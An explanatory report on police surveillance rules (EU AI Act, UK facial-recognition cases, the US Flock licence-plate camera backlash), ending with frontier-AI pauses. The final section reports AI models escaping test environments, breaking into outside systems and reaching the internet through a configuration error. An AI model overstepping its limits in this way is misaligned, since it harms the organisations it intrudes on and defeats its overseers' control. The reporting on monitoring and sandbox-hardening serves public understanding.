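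The Act is much looser about searches of recorded images, which it classes as high-risk but does not prohibit. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a judge or an administrative authority within 48 hours. But they need no approval to initially identify a possible suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Ordinary detective searches are of this kind, including the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

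These rules on recorded images were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed to postpone the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems, including these, until December 2027. They left the stricter prohibition on live police use in effect. In the meantime, police can search saved footage under national law and existing data protection rules.

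### Prague and Budapest

The ban has stopped at least one system. Police at Prague airport had run live facial recognition since 2018 and switched it off in the summer of 2025. Iuridicum Remedium, a Czech digital rights group that had campaigned against it, credited the AI Act.

Hungary tested the EU's partial ban more severely in March 2025, when Viktor Orbán's government outlawed gatherings that broke its restrictions on showing homosexuality to minors, which meant Pride marches. The same legislation let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, and extended its use to petty offences in general. Marchers risked fines of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

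Attending a banned march is not on the Act's list of serious crimes, so identifying marchers with live cameras would have been illegal. But Hungarian police send still images to a forensic institute, which searches a database, and the government could call that a search of recorded images. Campaigners answered that if the results came back during the march, they would affect marchers in the same way as live scanning. The Act's rules on recorded images were not yet in force, so marchers had clear protection under the Act only if a court accepted the campaigners' reading.

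Well over 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise them. Prosecutors did charge organisers, but in June 2026, after Orbán had lost power, they dropped the charges against a mayor and an activist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungarian Prosecutors Drop Pride-Related Charges* (2026). Two weeks later, HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reported that rules the authorities could use against marchers were still in force, although the police had accepted that year's event.

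Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LBGT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the new government's reforms an important but unfinished step, and Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026) covered a further vote in October. Lifting the restrictions on Pride would not by itself end face searches for petty offences, since the power to run them covers any such offence. Hungary shows how quickly a government can turn the technology on peaceful protesters. An election did more than the AI Act to change the government's policy.

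### Britain's rejected moratorium

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police began trials of live facial recognition in 2016 and 2017. In July 2019 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator* called for a moratorium on further trials until Parliament had passed a legal framework and the government had set up guidance and oversight. The committee argued that facial recognition, unlike DNA and fingerprints, had no statute of its own. The government's independent Biometrics Commissioner told the committee that most of the police service also wanted clear rules, because each new trial would otherwise face a legal challenge.

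The minister, Susan Williams, said that the police were acting within their powers and that trials were the way to find out what needed improving. Biometric Update's *UK government rejects live CCTV face biometrics moratorium* reported that the government turned the proposal down in its formal reply in March 2021.

The committee's proposed moratorium had a condition for lifting it but no end date. Parliament has still not passed the framework, so if the government had accepted the proposal in 2019, live facial recognition would have stayed off British streets for more than seven years. That might have pushed ministers to legislate sooner. It would also have prevented the arrests police have made with the technology since then.

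### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, took South Wales Police to court over live facial recognition, with the support of the campaign group Liberty. The force had used the technology at about 50 events and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces, with watchlists of 400 to 800 people. Bridges had been near the cameras twice, once when they scanned a shopping street and once outside a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist, and officers never stopped him.

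Bridges lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020) summarises the Court of Appeal's reasons. The European Convention on Human Rights, which British law incorporates, allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law". The police rules did not meet this standard because they did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go, which left too much to individual officers. The force had also prepared an inadequate data protection assessment and had not made reasonable enquiries about whether the software was biased by race or sex.

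But Bridges lost the argument that mattered most for a ban. The judges held that scanning him was proportionate, because the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. They added that a negligible effect on one person did not count for more because many others experienced it too. This has some logic, since a human rights claim concerns the claimant's own rights. But it weighs the benefit to the whole public against the effect on one man, and campaigners object mainly to the effect of scanning everybody.

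Campaigners won the case, but police could comply with the judgment by writing better rules, and South Wales Police did not appeal. *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, published by 5 Essex Chambers, whose barristers represented the force, said the ruling "signposts the amendments" that would let the force keep using the technology.

### How the Met rewrote its policy

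The Met had declared live facial recognition fully operational in January 2020, seven months before that ruling. On 23 February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The Met, which had already begun reviewing its policy, accepted that parts of it were unclear, asked the court to pause the case, and published a new policy on 11 September. Thompson received a settlement over the original claim, and he and Carlo then challenged the new policy.

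Judges Holgate and Farbey rejected that challenge on 21 April 2026. According to the High Court's judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the Met may now scan crowds only at hotspots for crime or missing people, during security operations such as those at major events, and in places where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be. A senior officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, taking account of any chilling effect on protest. The court found that these rules settled the questions of "who" and "where" on which South Wales Police had lost its case.

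The rules still allow a great deal. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes a crime hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across in the top quarter for its crime rate or for how fast crime is rising there. Because some areas qualify on only one measure, well over a quarter of areas that size could be eligible. The claimants commissioned a mathematician to show how much of London the policy covered, but the court refused to admit the evidence. It held that a broad power can be lawful as long as rules prevent arbitrary decisions.

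Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition was disproportionate or discriminatory, so the court did not settle either point. Page (2026) considers that this narrow framing left significant questions open (*The legality of police live facial recognition policy*). Starkey (2026) reported that the claimants planned to appeal (*High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*).

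### The police case for expansion

The Met's trials from 2016 to 2019 led directly to only eight arrests. Later results were much better. From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tested fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits them with 173 arrests, including those of people wanted for rape and kidnap. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, or about 2,700 for each arrest. The Met reported ten false alerts from some three million faces in the year to September 2025, though eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black.

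These figures undercut much of the older complaint that the technology does not work. They also suggest that British police get far more from live scanning than New Orleans police got from their official searches of still images. The claim about overall crime is weaker. The Home Office says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

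Police also use the technology on people they do not expect to arrest. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. These checks extend the technology from finding wanted suspects to supervising people with a criminal record. Many people would support the checks, but nothing in the technology prevents police from adding other groups.

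In June 2026 the Met announced that it would put dozens of fixed cameras on street furniture in central London by the end of the year. Its commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals". Akiko Hart, Liberty's director, told Foot that the force should pause its use of facial recognition until there was a law. The parliamentary committee had asked for much the same in 2019, but by now the police could cite hundreds of arrests in response.

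### The law Britain is planning

The British government opened a consultation on police use of facial recognition in December 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation. Ministers partly accepted the point. On 4 November 2026 they promised a statute, a legal code of practice and an independent watchdog. Police would have to use independently tested software, and the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. The government was also spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

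The plan is far more permissive than Article 5. Police could scan a crowd when officers believe wanted people could be in the area, which is nearly always true in a large city. The published outline does not require a judge's approval or limit live use to a list of serious crimes.

William Webster, the government's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the proposals, but his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) points out that the government has not said how it will define necessity and proportionality, who will judge whether a particular use is acceptable, or whether the watchdog will have enough money. On 17 November, with the Met's central London cameras due within six weeks, Webster was still waiting for ministers to bring the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules, before Parliament.

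## The campaign against Flock licence plate cameras

Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, makes most of the licence plate readers on American roads. A few cities cancelled their contracts with it in 2025, when the main worry was that immigration agents could search the records. Reports then spread that police officers had used the cameras to follow former partners, and more than 90 cities and counties pulled out in August 2026 alone. Detroit's council had refused in 2020 to take away a tool its police already used, but many councils have now taken such a tool away. Two Republican governors have also restricted the cameras.

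### What Flock sells

Flock's licence plate readers record a vehicle's make, model and colour as well as its plate, so police can search for a type of car. Flock says the devices do not identify the people inside or record continuously. It can also add its software to cameras a city already owns. In New Bedford, a Massachusetts port city of about 100,000 people, 13 of the 20 Flock cameras were of this kind, according to The New Bedford Light, a local news site.

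Volunteers for DeFlock, a project that maps licence plate readers, have located more than 135,000 of them across the country, and Flock made four out of five, according to ABC News' *Flock cameras trigger nationwide backlash over privacy concerns, police abuse* (2026). That comes to about 108,000 Flock cameras. The true number could be higher, since volunteers can only map the cameras they notice.

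Police departments buy the cameras partly for the shared search network. Each department chooses whether to share its records with selected nearby agencies or with agencies nationwide. If it shares nationwide, an officer in Texas who searches for a car also searches that department's records, often with those of thousands of others.

The sharing setting made a large difference in New Bedford. In November 2025, when the city shared its records nationwide for most of the month, thousands of agencies made more than 300,000 searches that included them. The police chief, Jason Thody, then limited sharing to Massachusetts and Rhode Island, and in December fewer than 100 agencies made about 27,000 searches. Most of the 300,000 searches probably had nothing to do with New Bedford, because one nationwide search adds an entry to the log of every department it covers. But officers at all of those agencies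 could have looked up a New Bedford driver without asking anyone in the city.

New Bedford's officers needed only a link to an investigation to search, not a warrant or even reasonable suspicion. They were supposed to enter a case or report number, but the reasons they typed in 2025 included "Cuba", "hot" and "suss white volvo". Thody acknowledged that even with the network restricted, a Texas department could telephone a Massachusetts one and ask it to run the search.

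### Immigration searches and the first cancellations

The news site 404 Media reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, was getting plate searches through local police. In August 2025 Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged that the company had run "limited pilots" with Customs and Border Protection and had paused them. Flock announced stricter limits on federal access in October.

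That did not satisfy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where councillors worried that sharing the data would break a city law against helping with immigration enforcement. Cambridge ended its contract, as did Austin, Texas, and Eugene, Oregon. In another case from 2025, reported by the public radio station CAI (2026), a Texas sheriff's office used licence plate readers to track a woman after what the authorities called a self-administered abortion. An officer wrote that the search was for her safety because there was so much blood in her home.

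These were mostly liberal cities with their own immigration policies. People who wanted more deportations had little reason to object to the cameras on that ground.

### Officers who tracked their partners

In 2026 the best-known cases of alleged misuse involved police officers. Kentucky authorities arrested one in August and alleged that he had used Flock cameras to track his ex-girlfriend more than 2,000 times. The police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees that month over alleged misuse. Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, reported further cases involving eight officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, and an officer in Lufkin, Texas, who was facing 100 felony charges.

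In these cases the cameras read the right plates and the searches returned accurate results, which is why they were useful for stalking. Facial recognition companies could answer the complaint about bias by improving their products, but a more accurate plate reader makes this kind of misuse easier.

The victims also made it hard for people to regard the problem as someone else's. While opponents of Total Information Awareness had to ask readers to imagine themselves as victims of an unfinished system, Flock's opponents could point to real people whose only connection with the police was a past relationship with an officer. Almost anyone who drives could be in that position, whatever their race, immigration status or politics.

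ABC News' sources also linked the anger to wider unease about AI acting beyond human oversight. Jay Stanley of the ACLU, who has worked on privacy for more than two decades, told ABC he had never seen a bigger or more grassroots revolt over privacy. At a San Diego council meeting, a man dressed as Darth Vader mockingly urged officials to keep using Flock so that "we can follow and surveil the rebel scum".

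Defenders can fairly reply that officers misused police databases long before Flock existed, and that Flock's logs make it possible to catch them. But the logs prevent little misuse unless somebody reads them, and the Kentucky officer allegedly made more than 2,000 searches before his arrest.

Misreadings also did harm. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles alleged that police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

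### How many places have left

Smalley reported on 8 September that local governments had ended more than 200 Flock contracts since 2021, according to a count by Secure Justice, the privacy group that sued San Francisco over face searches. More than 90 of those terminations came in August 2026. ABC News cited a much lower count by Politico, which found that more than 50 cities and counties had cancelled or deactivated licence plate cameras "so far this year".

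The two counts differ mainly because Politico published its figure on 9 August, before most of that month's cancellations. Politico also counted cameras from makers other than Flock. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* covers only Flock, but it includes sheriffs and institutions as well as cities and counties, and suspensions and decisions not to renew as well as terminations. Volunteers maintain its spreadsheet, which records the dates of votes, announcements or news reports, not the dates the cameras were turned off.

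Secure Justice campaigns for cities to drop the technology, so it has an incentive to count generously, but its tracker links to sources that others can check. A fairer criticism is that the tracker records departures without showing whether they last. In July, for example, the Los Angeles police announced that they would not renew their contract because its terms gave Flock ownership of the data. The announcement fits the tracker's definition of a departure, but in September the department was still negotiating with the company.

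Even 200 departures are a small share of Flock's business, since thousands of police agencies use its cameras. Some attempts to cancel contracts also failed. In Newburgh, New York, a vote to cancel failed in August after councillors argued over whether the resolution went far enough, according to WAMC's *Newburgh City Council can't get Flock ban over the line* (2026).

### Texas, Florida and the vandals

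On 28 August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. The Texas Tribune was about to report that a state agency had quietly used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to build a large Flock network. El Paso and several smaller places then ended their own contracts.

Three days later Florida's transport department barred all licence plate readers, not just Flock's, from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis, also a Republican, had said that if Floridians wanted to drive to a roadside store, it was "really none of the government's damn business", and warned of a "digital AI surveillance state". Several sheriffs went further and stopped using Flock cameras on any road.

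Neither order restricts most local policing. Texas cities can still buy Flock cameras with their own money, and Florida police can still put plate readers on city streets. Neither order went through a legislature, so a governor or department could withdraw it as quickly as it was issued. The orders' main effect was probably to let conservative sheriffs and councils reject the cameras without seeming to side with the left.

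Some opponents have vandalized Flock cameras, sawing down or shooting some of them. The vandalism has reached at least 36 states, according to NPR reporting cited by ABC News. Others protested peacefully, including with a march to Flock's Boston offices and a rally of hundreds outside its annual conference in Atlanta. The vandalism showed how angry some people were, but it also let supporters of the cameras portray their critics as criminals. It is hard to say whether the vandalism changed any votes.

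### San Diego

About ten years ago, San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors to collect data on traffic, among other things, but public opposition ended the scheme. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article that the local campaign group PANA republished, describes this history. In 2023 the council approved a contract with Flock, and it renewed its support several times.

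The city has a surveillance oversight ordinance, a local version of the model law that the ACLU promotes. Under it, the council reviews each technology every year and can cancel its authorisation. In mid-2026 a majority voted to keep Flock. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster KPBS that PANA republished, describes how that majority disappeared over the next five months.

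In September the local ACLU sued the city over the cameras. In October Stephen Whitburn, a council member who had voted for the contract several times, withdrew his support because immigrant families were afraid of the cameras. A council committee then voted unanimously to stop using them. The mayor, Todd Gloria, still defended the cameras that month, saying that limiting them meant "making life easier for criminals".

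On 12 November KPBS reported that the police department had allegedly used Flock to track one of its officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Raul Campillo, another supporter on the council, withdrew his backing the same day, giving opponents a likely 6–3 majority, enough to override a veto. Gloria announced the next day that he would not veto the council's decision. The council president had already moved the annual review forward from December, and on 16 November the council voted 7–0 to end the use of licence plate readers.

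Gloria had called San Diego's safeguards among the strongest in the country, but they did not prevent the alleged misuse, which involved the department and not just a rogue officer. The annual review did give campaigners another vote only months after they had lost one. Without it, they would have had to persuade the council to reopen a contract it had just approved.

The vote also covered 500 cameras on streetlights, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). Gloria promised to switch the system off within 24 hours, and Ludy (2026) reported in *San Diego begins process to remove Flock license plate cameras* that the city would take the Flock cameras down by 1 February 2027. The vote withdrew permission but did not impose a ban, so a later council could authorise readers again, as happened after the first streetlight scheme.

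### New Bedford

New Bedford's police ordered their cameras in November 2024 for $81,000 and installed them early the next year without telling the public. The budget listed only an "annual subscription" with Insight Public Sector, the company that handled the sale. All seven councillors who answered The New Bedford Light in July 2026 said they had learned about the cameras only in recent weeks or months. Yet the ACLU's list of Massachusetts departments using plate readers as of July 2025, which Boston 25 News published, included New Bedford.

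In July 2026 Thody told The New Bedford Light that if someone abused the network, "the whole system is going to lose credibility". Within weeks a police review found that one of his officers had allegedly used the cameras to track her ex-girlfriend, and he suspended the system. GBH (2026) reports that protesters shut down a council meeting, and that on 25 August the council voted unanimously to ask the city to remove or cover the cameras.

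Thody's suspension was voluntary, and the department could end it at any time. In late September the council passed a temporary ordinance to keep the cameras off. One councillor, Shane Burgo, wanted "tangible" regulation within months rather than a permanent ban, according to Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*. On 8 October the city gave Flock notice that it would not renew the contract, which ran out on 12 November.

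The mayor, Jon Mitchell, vetoed the temporary ban. On 9 November he proposed his own rules for plate readers and said they could become "the national model", though a lawyer for the ACLU disagreed (Bianchi, 2026, *Mitchell puts forth his own license plate reader ordinance*). Rules like these had replaced the bans in Virginia and New Orleans as a compromise, but the compromise failed in New Bedford, where the council voted 8–3 on 25 November to override Mitchell's veto of an ordinance prohibiting city use of the cameras (Focal News, 2026, *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras*).

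An override takes two-thirds of the 11 members, so it needed at least eight votes. Mitchell said the council had thrown "the baby out with the bathwater". It is unclear from reports whether the ordinance has an end date. The New Bedford Light called the ban that Mitchell vetoed temporary, while Focal News describes the final ordinance simply as a prohibition. If it expires, its supporters will need another vote to keep it, as the supporters of California's measure did in 2022.

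The cameras had been off since August and the contract had already ended. This may have made the last step easier, because the police had managed without the cameras for three months and the council was only asking them to continue.

### Providence

Providence, Rhode Island, has 60 Flock cameras. In October its council president, Rachel Miller, introduced an ordinance against all licence plate readers, which its sponsors called a favourite tool of ICE. The sponsors cited audits by Rhode Island College students, which found that outside organisations had accessed the city's data millions of times, some of them without the required agreements (Providence City Council, 2026). The total has the same weakness as New Bedford's total, but the missing agreements are a more serious complaint.

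The council gave the ordinance final approval on 3 December by 9 votes to 3. Mayor Brett Smiley promised a veto, which takes 10 votes to override. Three of the 15 members did not vote, so the ban probably depends on them. On 7 December, News Radio 920 AM's *Mayor Promises Veto Of Council Ban Of Automated Reading Cameras* (2026) reported that the veto was still expected and that the mayor's office had not given a date.

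Opinion in Rhode Island had changed quickly. In January the town council in Bristol approved a Flock camera, with quarterly audits and a review after a year, according to The Hawks' Herald, a student newspaper. The vote followed an investigation into a shooting at Brown University in Providence. By October the governor, Dan McKee, had extended a statewide pause on new readers indefinitely, and his elected successor, Helena Foulkes, supports keeping it until the state settles questions about security and privacy.

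### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Smiley credits the Providence cameras with helping police find a stabbing suspect within hours and with aiding cases involving missing children, fatal hit-and-runs and the Brown shooting, according to Focal News' *Providence City Council Bans Flock Cameras* (2026). Rhode Island's police chiefs add that criminals cross city boundaries and the network lets police forces follow them. These claims are plausible, since a plate is often the best lead police have in a hit-and-run, and a camera may have the only record of it.

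Such cases show that the cameras sometimes help, but not how often, or how many of the suspects police would have found anyway. A better test would compare the share of car thefts and shootings that police solve in similar cities with and without cameras. The cancellations of 2026 could make this comparison possible, if researchers account for any differences between cities that cancel and cities that keep the system. So far, the mayors and police chiefs who defended the cameras in these disputes have mostly offered examples. Matt Ross, a policing expert, told GBH that the benefits might not justify the harm to civil liberties.

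Campillo and Tempe's mayor, Corey Woods, turned against the cameras while still saying that they worked. They had concluded that the police could not be trusted with the cameras, and evidence that the cameras help solve crimes does not address that objection.

### Flock's concessions

In August 2026 Flock cut its default storage period for records from 30 days to seven and added an "Evidence Mode" that preserves data needed for an investigation. Shorter storage limits what a stalker or an immigration agent can learn about someone's past movements, but it does much less to stop an officer who searches for the same car every day, as the Kentucky officer could have done.

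Cities can also change the default. San Jose, California, kept its plate records for a year until its council approved a plan to cut that to 30 days and ban cameras near places of worship and some health facilities, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. Some cities, like San Jose, still prefer tighter rules to cancellation. But Flock's concessions came in the same month as the largest wave of departures. By then, many officials had stopped trusting the company or their own police.

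Flock kept some of the terms its customers disliked. New Bedford's agreement gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use the city's data to improve its products, and the Los Angeles police were still arguing in September over who owned their data.

### Replacing Flock with another supplier

A city that leaves Flock can buy the same kind of camera elsewhere. DeFlock counts about 27,000 licence plate readers on American roads made by other companies. Axon, the body camera company that declined to add facial recognition in 2019, now sells a plate reader called Outpost.

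In March 2026 the council of Tempe, Arizona, approved a free 60-day trial of three Axon readers as a possible alternative to Flock. In August the city turned off all 33 of its Flock cameras and decided not to hire another company, according to Centers (2026), in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*, published in the conservative outlet Blaze Media. Over those five months, news about police misuse had turned a complaint about one company into an objection to the technology.

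Nobody seems to have counted how many places replaced Flock with another supplier. Secure Justice's tracker lists the date, agency, state and type of action for each departure, but not what the agency bought next, so the number of terminations doesn't show how many places now have less surveillance. The wording of each decision gives some idea of how easily police could switch suppliers.

| Place | What the decision stops | Does it cover other suppliers? |
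|---|---|---|
| Texas | State agencies' spending on Flock cameras | No, as Smalley describes it |
| Florida | All readers on state highways | Yes, but only on those roads |
| Los Angeles | Renewal of the Flock contract | No, but any new contract needs public input and a commission vote |
| San Diego | The city's use of plate readers | Yes, unless the council authorises another system |
| New Bedford | City use of the cameras | Yes, according to Focal News |
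| Providence | City use of any plate reader, if the ordinance survives the veto | Yes, including similar tools for locating vehicles |

Campaigners in the last three cities won, or nearly won, a decision about the technology rather than the company. Such a decision keeps a city from switching to another brand of camera, but it doesn't cover cameras in neighbouring towns. New Bedford bought its cameras because Dartmouth, Fairhaven, Fall River and three other nearby towns already had them, and the police wanted to fill the gap. Residents who drive into those towns may still pass a camera, and a New Bedford detective may still be able to ask a colleague there to look up a plate, as San Francisco's officers asked colleagues elsewhere to look up faces.

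## Companies that paused themselves, in 2020 and in 2026

Cities that cancelled their Flock contracts could usually buy from another supplier. In June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's murder, the suppliers themselves acted, and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft voluntarily limited their sales of facial recognition over four days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of frontier AI, voluntarily paused parts of their own training after their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers.

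### Three promises in June 2020

On 8 June 2020 Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wrote to members of Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software. He set no end date and no conditions for returning to the market. He also opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and called for a national debate on whether police should use facial recognition. IBM gave up little revenue by withdrawing the product.

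Amazon followed on 10 June with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, the service that the ACLU had tested on members of Congress. Amazon had defended Rekognition for two years, including against a 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that it misidentified the sex of darker-skinned women 31% of the time. Groups searching for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using Rekognition. Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to write rules and that a year might give it enough time.

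A day later Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He added that it had no such customers at the time.

The promises differed most in what would happen if Congress did nothing. Amazon's would expire in June 2021, Microsoft's would continue, and IBM's did not depend on Congress. The House passed a policing bill in June 2020, but the Senate never did, and there is still no national law on police use of facial recognition.

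### What followed

In May 2021, a few weeks before its moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice". Amazon needed only its own management to agree, whereas extending California's moratorium a year later required 21 votes in the state Senate, which supporters failed to get.

Amazon's moratorium is narrow. Its terms of service bar police departments from using Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition to search images and video for weapons, nudity and other identifying details. Amazon replied that nothing in the listing showed a breach, since Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces. That may well be true, but outsiders could not verify it.

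IBM's 2020 letter to Congress also promised only to stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, though many people who read the headlines probably thought the company had left the field. In August 2023, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, including a face-matching function for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 commitments because the system was not general-purpose and could not scan crowds on video.

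Microsoft's promise covered police departments in the United States, and Smith did not mention federal agencies or foreign police. Within a week the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to sell facial recognition to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018. The company tightened its rules in 2024, when it barred US police from using OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud service.

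The larger weakness was that most police forces bought facial recognition from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, DataWorks Plus and Clearview AI rather than from these companies, and the specialists went on selling. Detroit's council renewed its DataWorks Plus contract that September, and ICE bought Clearview licences in August. The promises therefore took very little facial recognition away from police. They did keep the engineering and sales resources of three very large companies out of the police market, and nobody can measure how much it would have grown with them.

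Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, was better placed to hold back face matching on those cameras. In June 2019 it accepted its outside ethics board's advice and said it would not sell the feature "at this time", though it would continue research. A smaller rival, Wolfcom, was developing the feature by 2020. In 2022 nine of the board's 12 members resigned over Axon's plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools.

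In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with facial recognition against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, but they got no alerts on the street because staff reviewed the matches later. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, called the trial early field research, not a product launch, and said it could inform later evaluations in the United States. The board's former chair, Barry Friedman, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate. The trial didn't break Axon's promise, which was only not to sell the feature for now, but it showed that the company's refusal had been a delay.

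### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic had promised more in writing than any of the facial recognition companies, whose 2020 promises concerned only sales. Its promise covered research and development. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, the company said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their capabilities outgrew its safety procedures, according to PC Gamer.

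On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its broader promise to pause. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that, according to the company, the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and others did not, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay when it was both ahead of its rivals and facing a significant risk of catastrophe.

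The history of facial recognition gives this argument some support, since police who could not buy from Amazon bought from other companies. But the argument depends on rivals carrying on regardless. It also has little bearing on the case the original promise was for, in which a company has found that it cannot control its own model, because another company's carelessness would not make that model any safer to train.

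### OpenAI pauses twice

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the incident the company stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let work resume gradually.

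Separately, on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required the company to slow development at that level. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, and had voluntarily told the White House of its plans.

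On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, with rewards for completing tasks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

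It is unclear when the two weeks began, and OpenAI did not answer that question, according to an agency report in the Shepparton News. The company's post describes the pause in the past tense, so the public probably learned of it when it was over or nearly over. Astra began to reach customers in early September, days before a Fortune (2026) report on 8 September. The pause may have delayed the release, but not by long.

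On 20 September another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused again and announced the pause on 25 September, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). This time it halted training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again.

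OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after the announcement, but did not say so until 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the September statement would have thought the training was still on hold.

The pauses led to changes. After the August pause, OpenAI required stronger isolation for its riskier work, along with monitoring that it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models. In the September pause, it barred internet access during frontier training and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. But a model had got online in September despite the earlier security work, so two weeks had not been enough to secure everything.

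### What Anthropic did meanwhile

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, it said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the two companies as publicly diverging. At the end of the month, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some work too.

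According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and had briefly stopped its own. It had also stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some of those environments were still on hold. The dates suggest that at least part of this pause happened while the company was arguing that it did not need one. The company's argument and the Axios report can both be true, because the argument was about a halt on its most capable models and the report was about particular kinds of training. But reporters comparing the two companies in mid-August were missing much of the relevant information.

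Anthropic's next delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and the security of its weights, and said the delay would be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety work.

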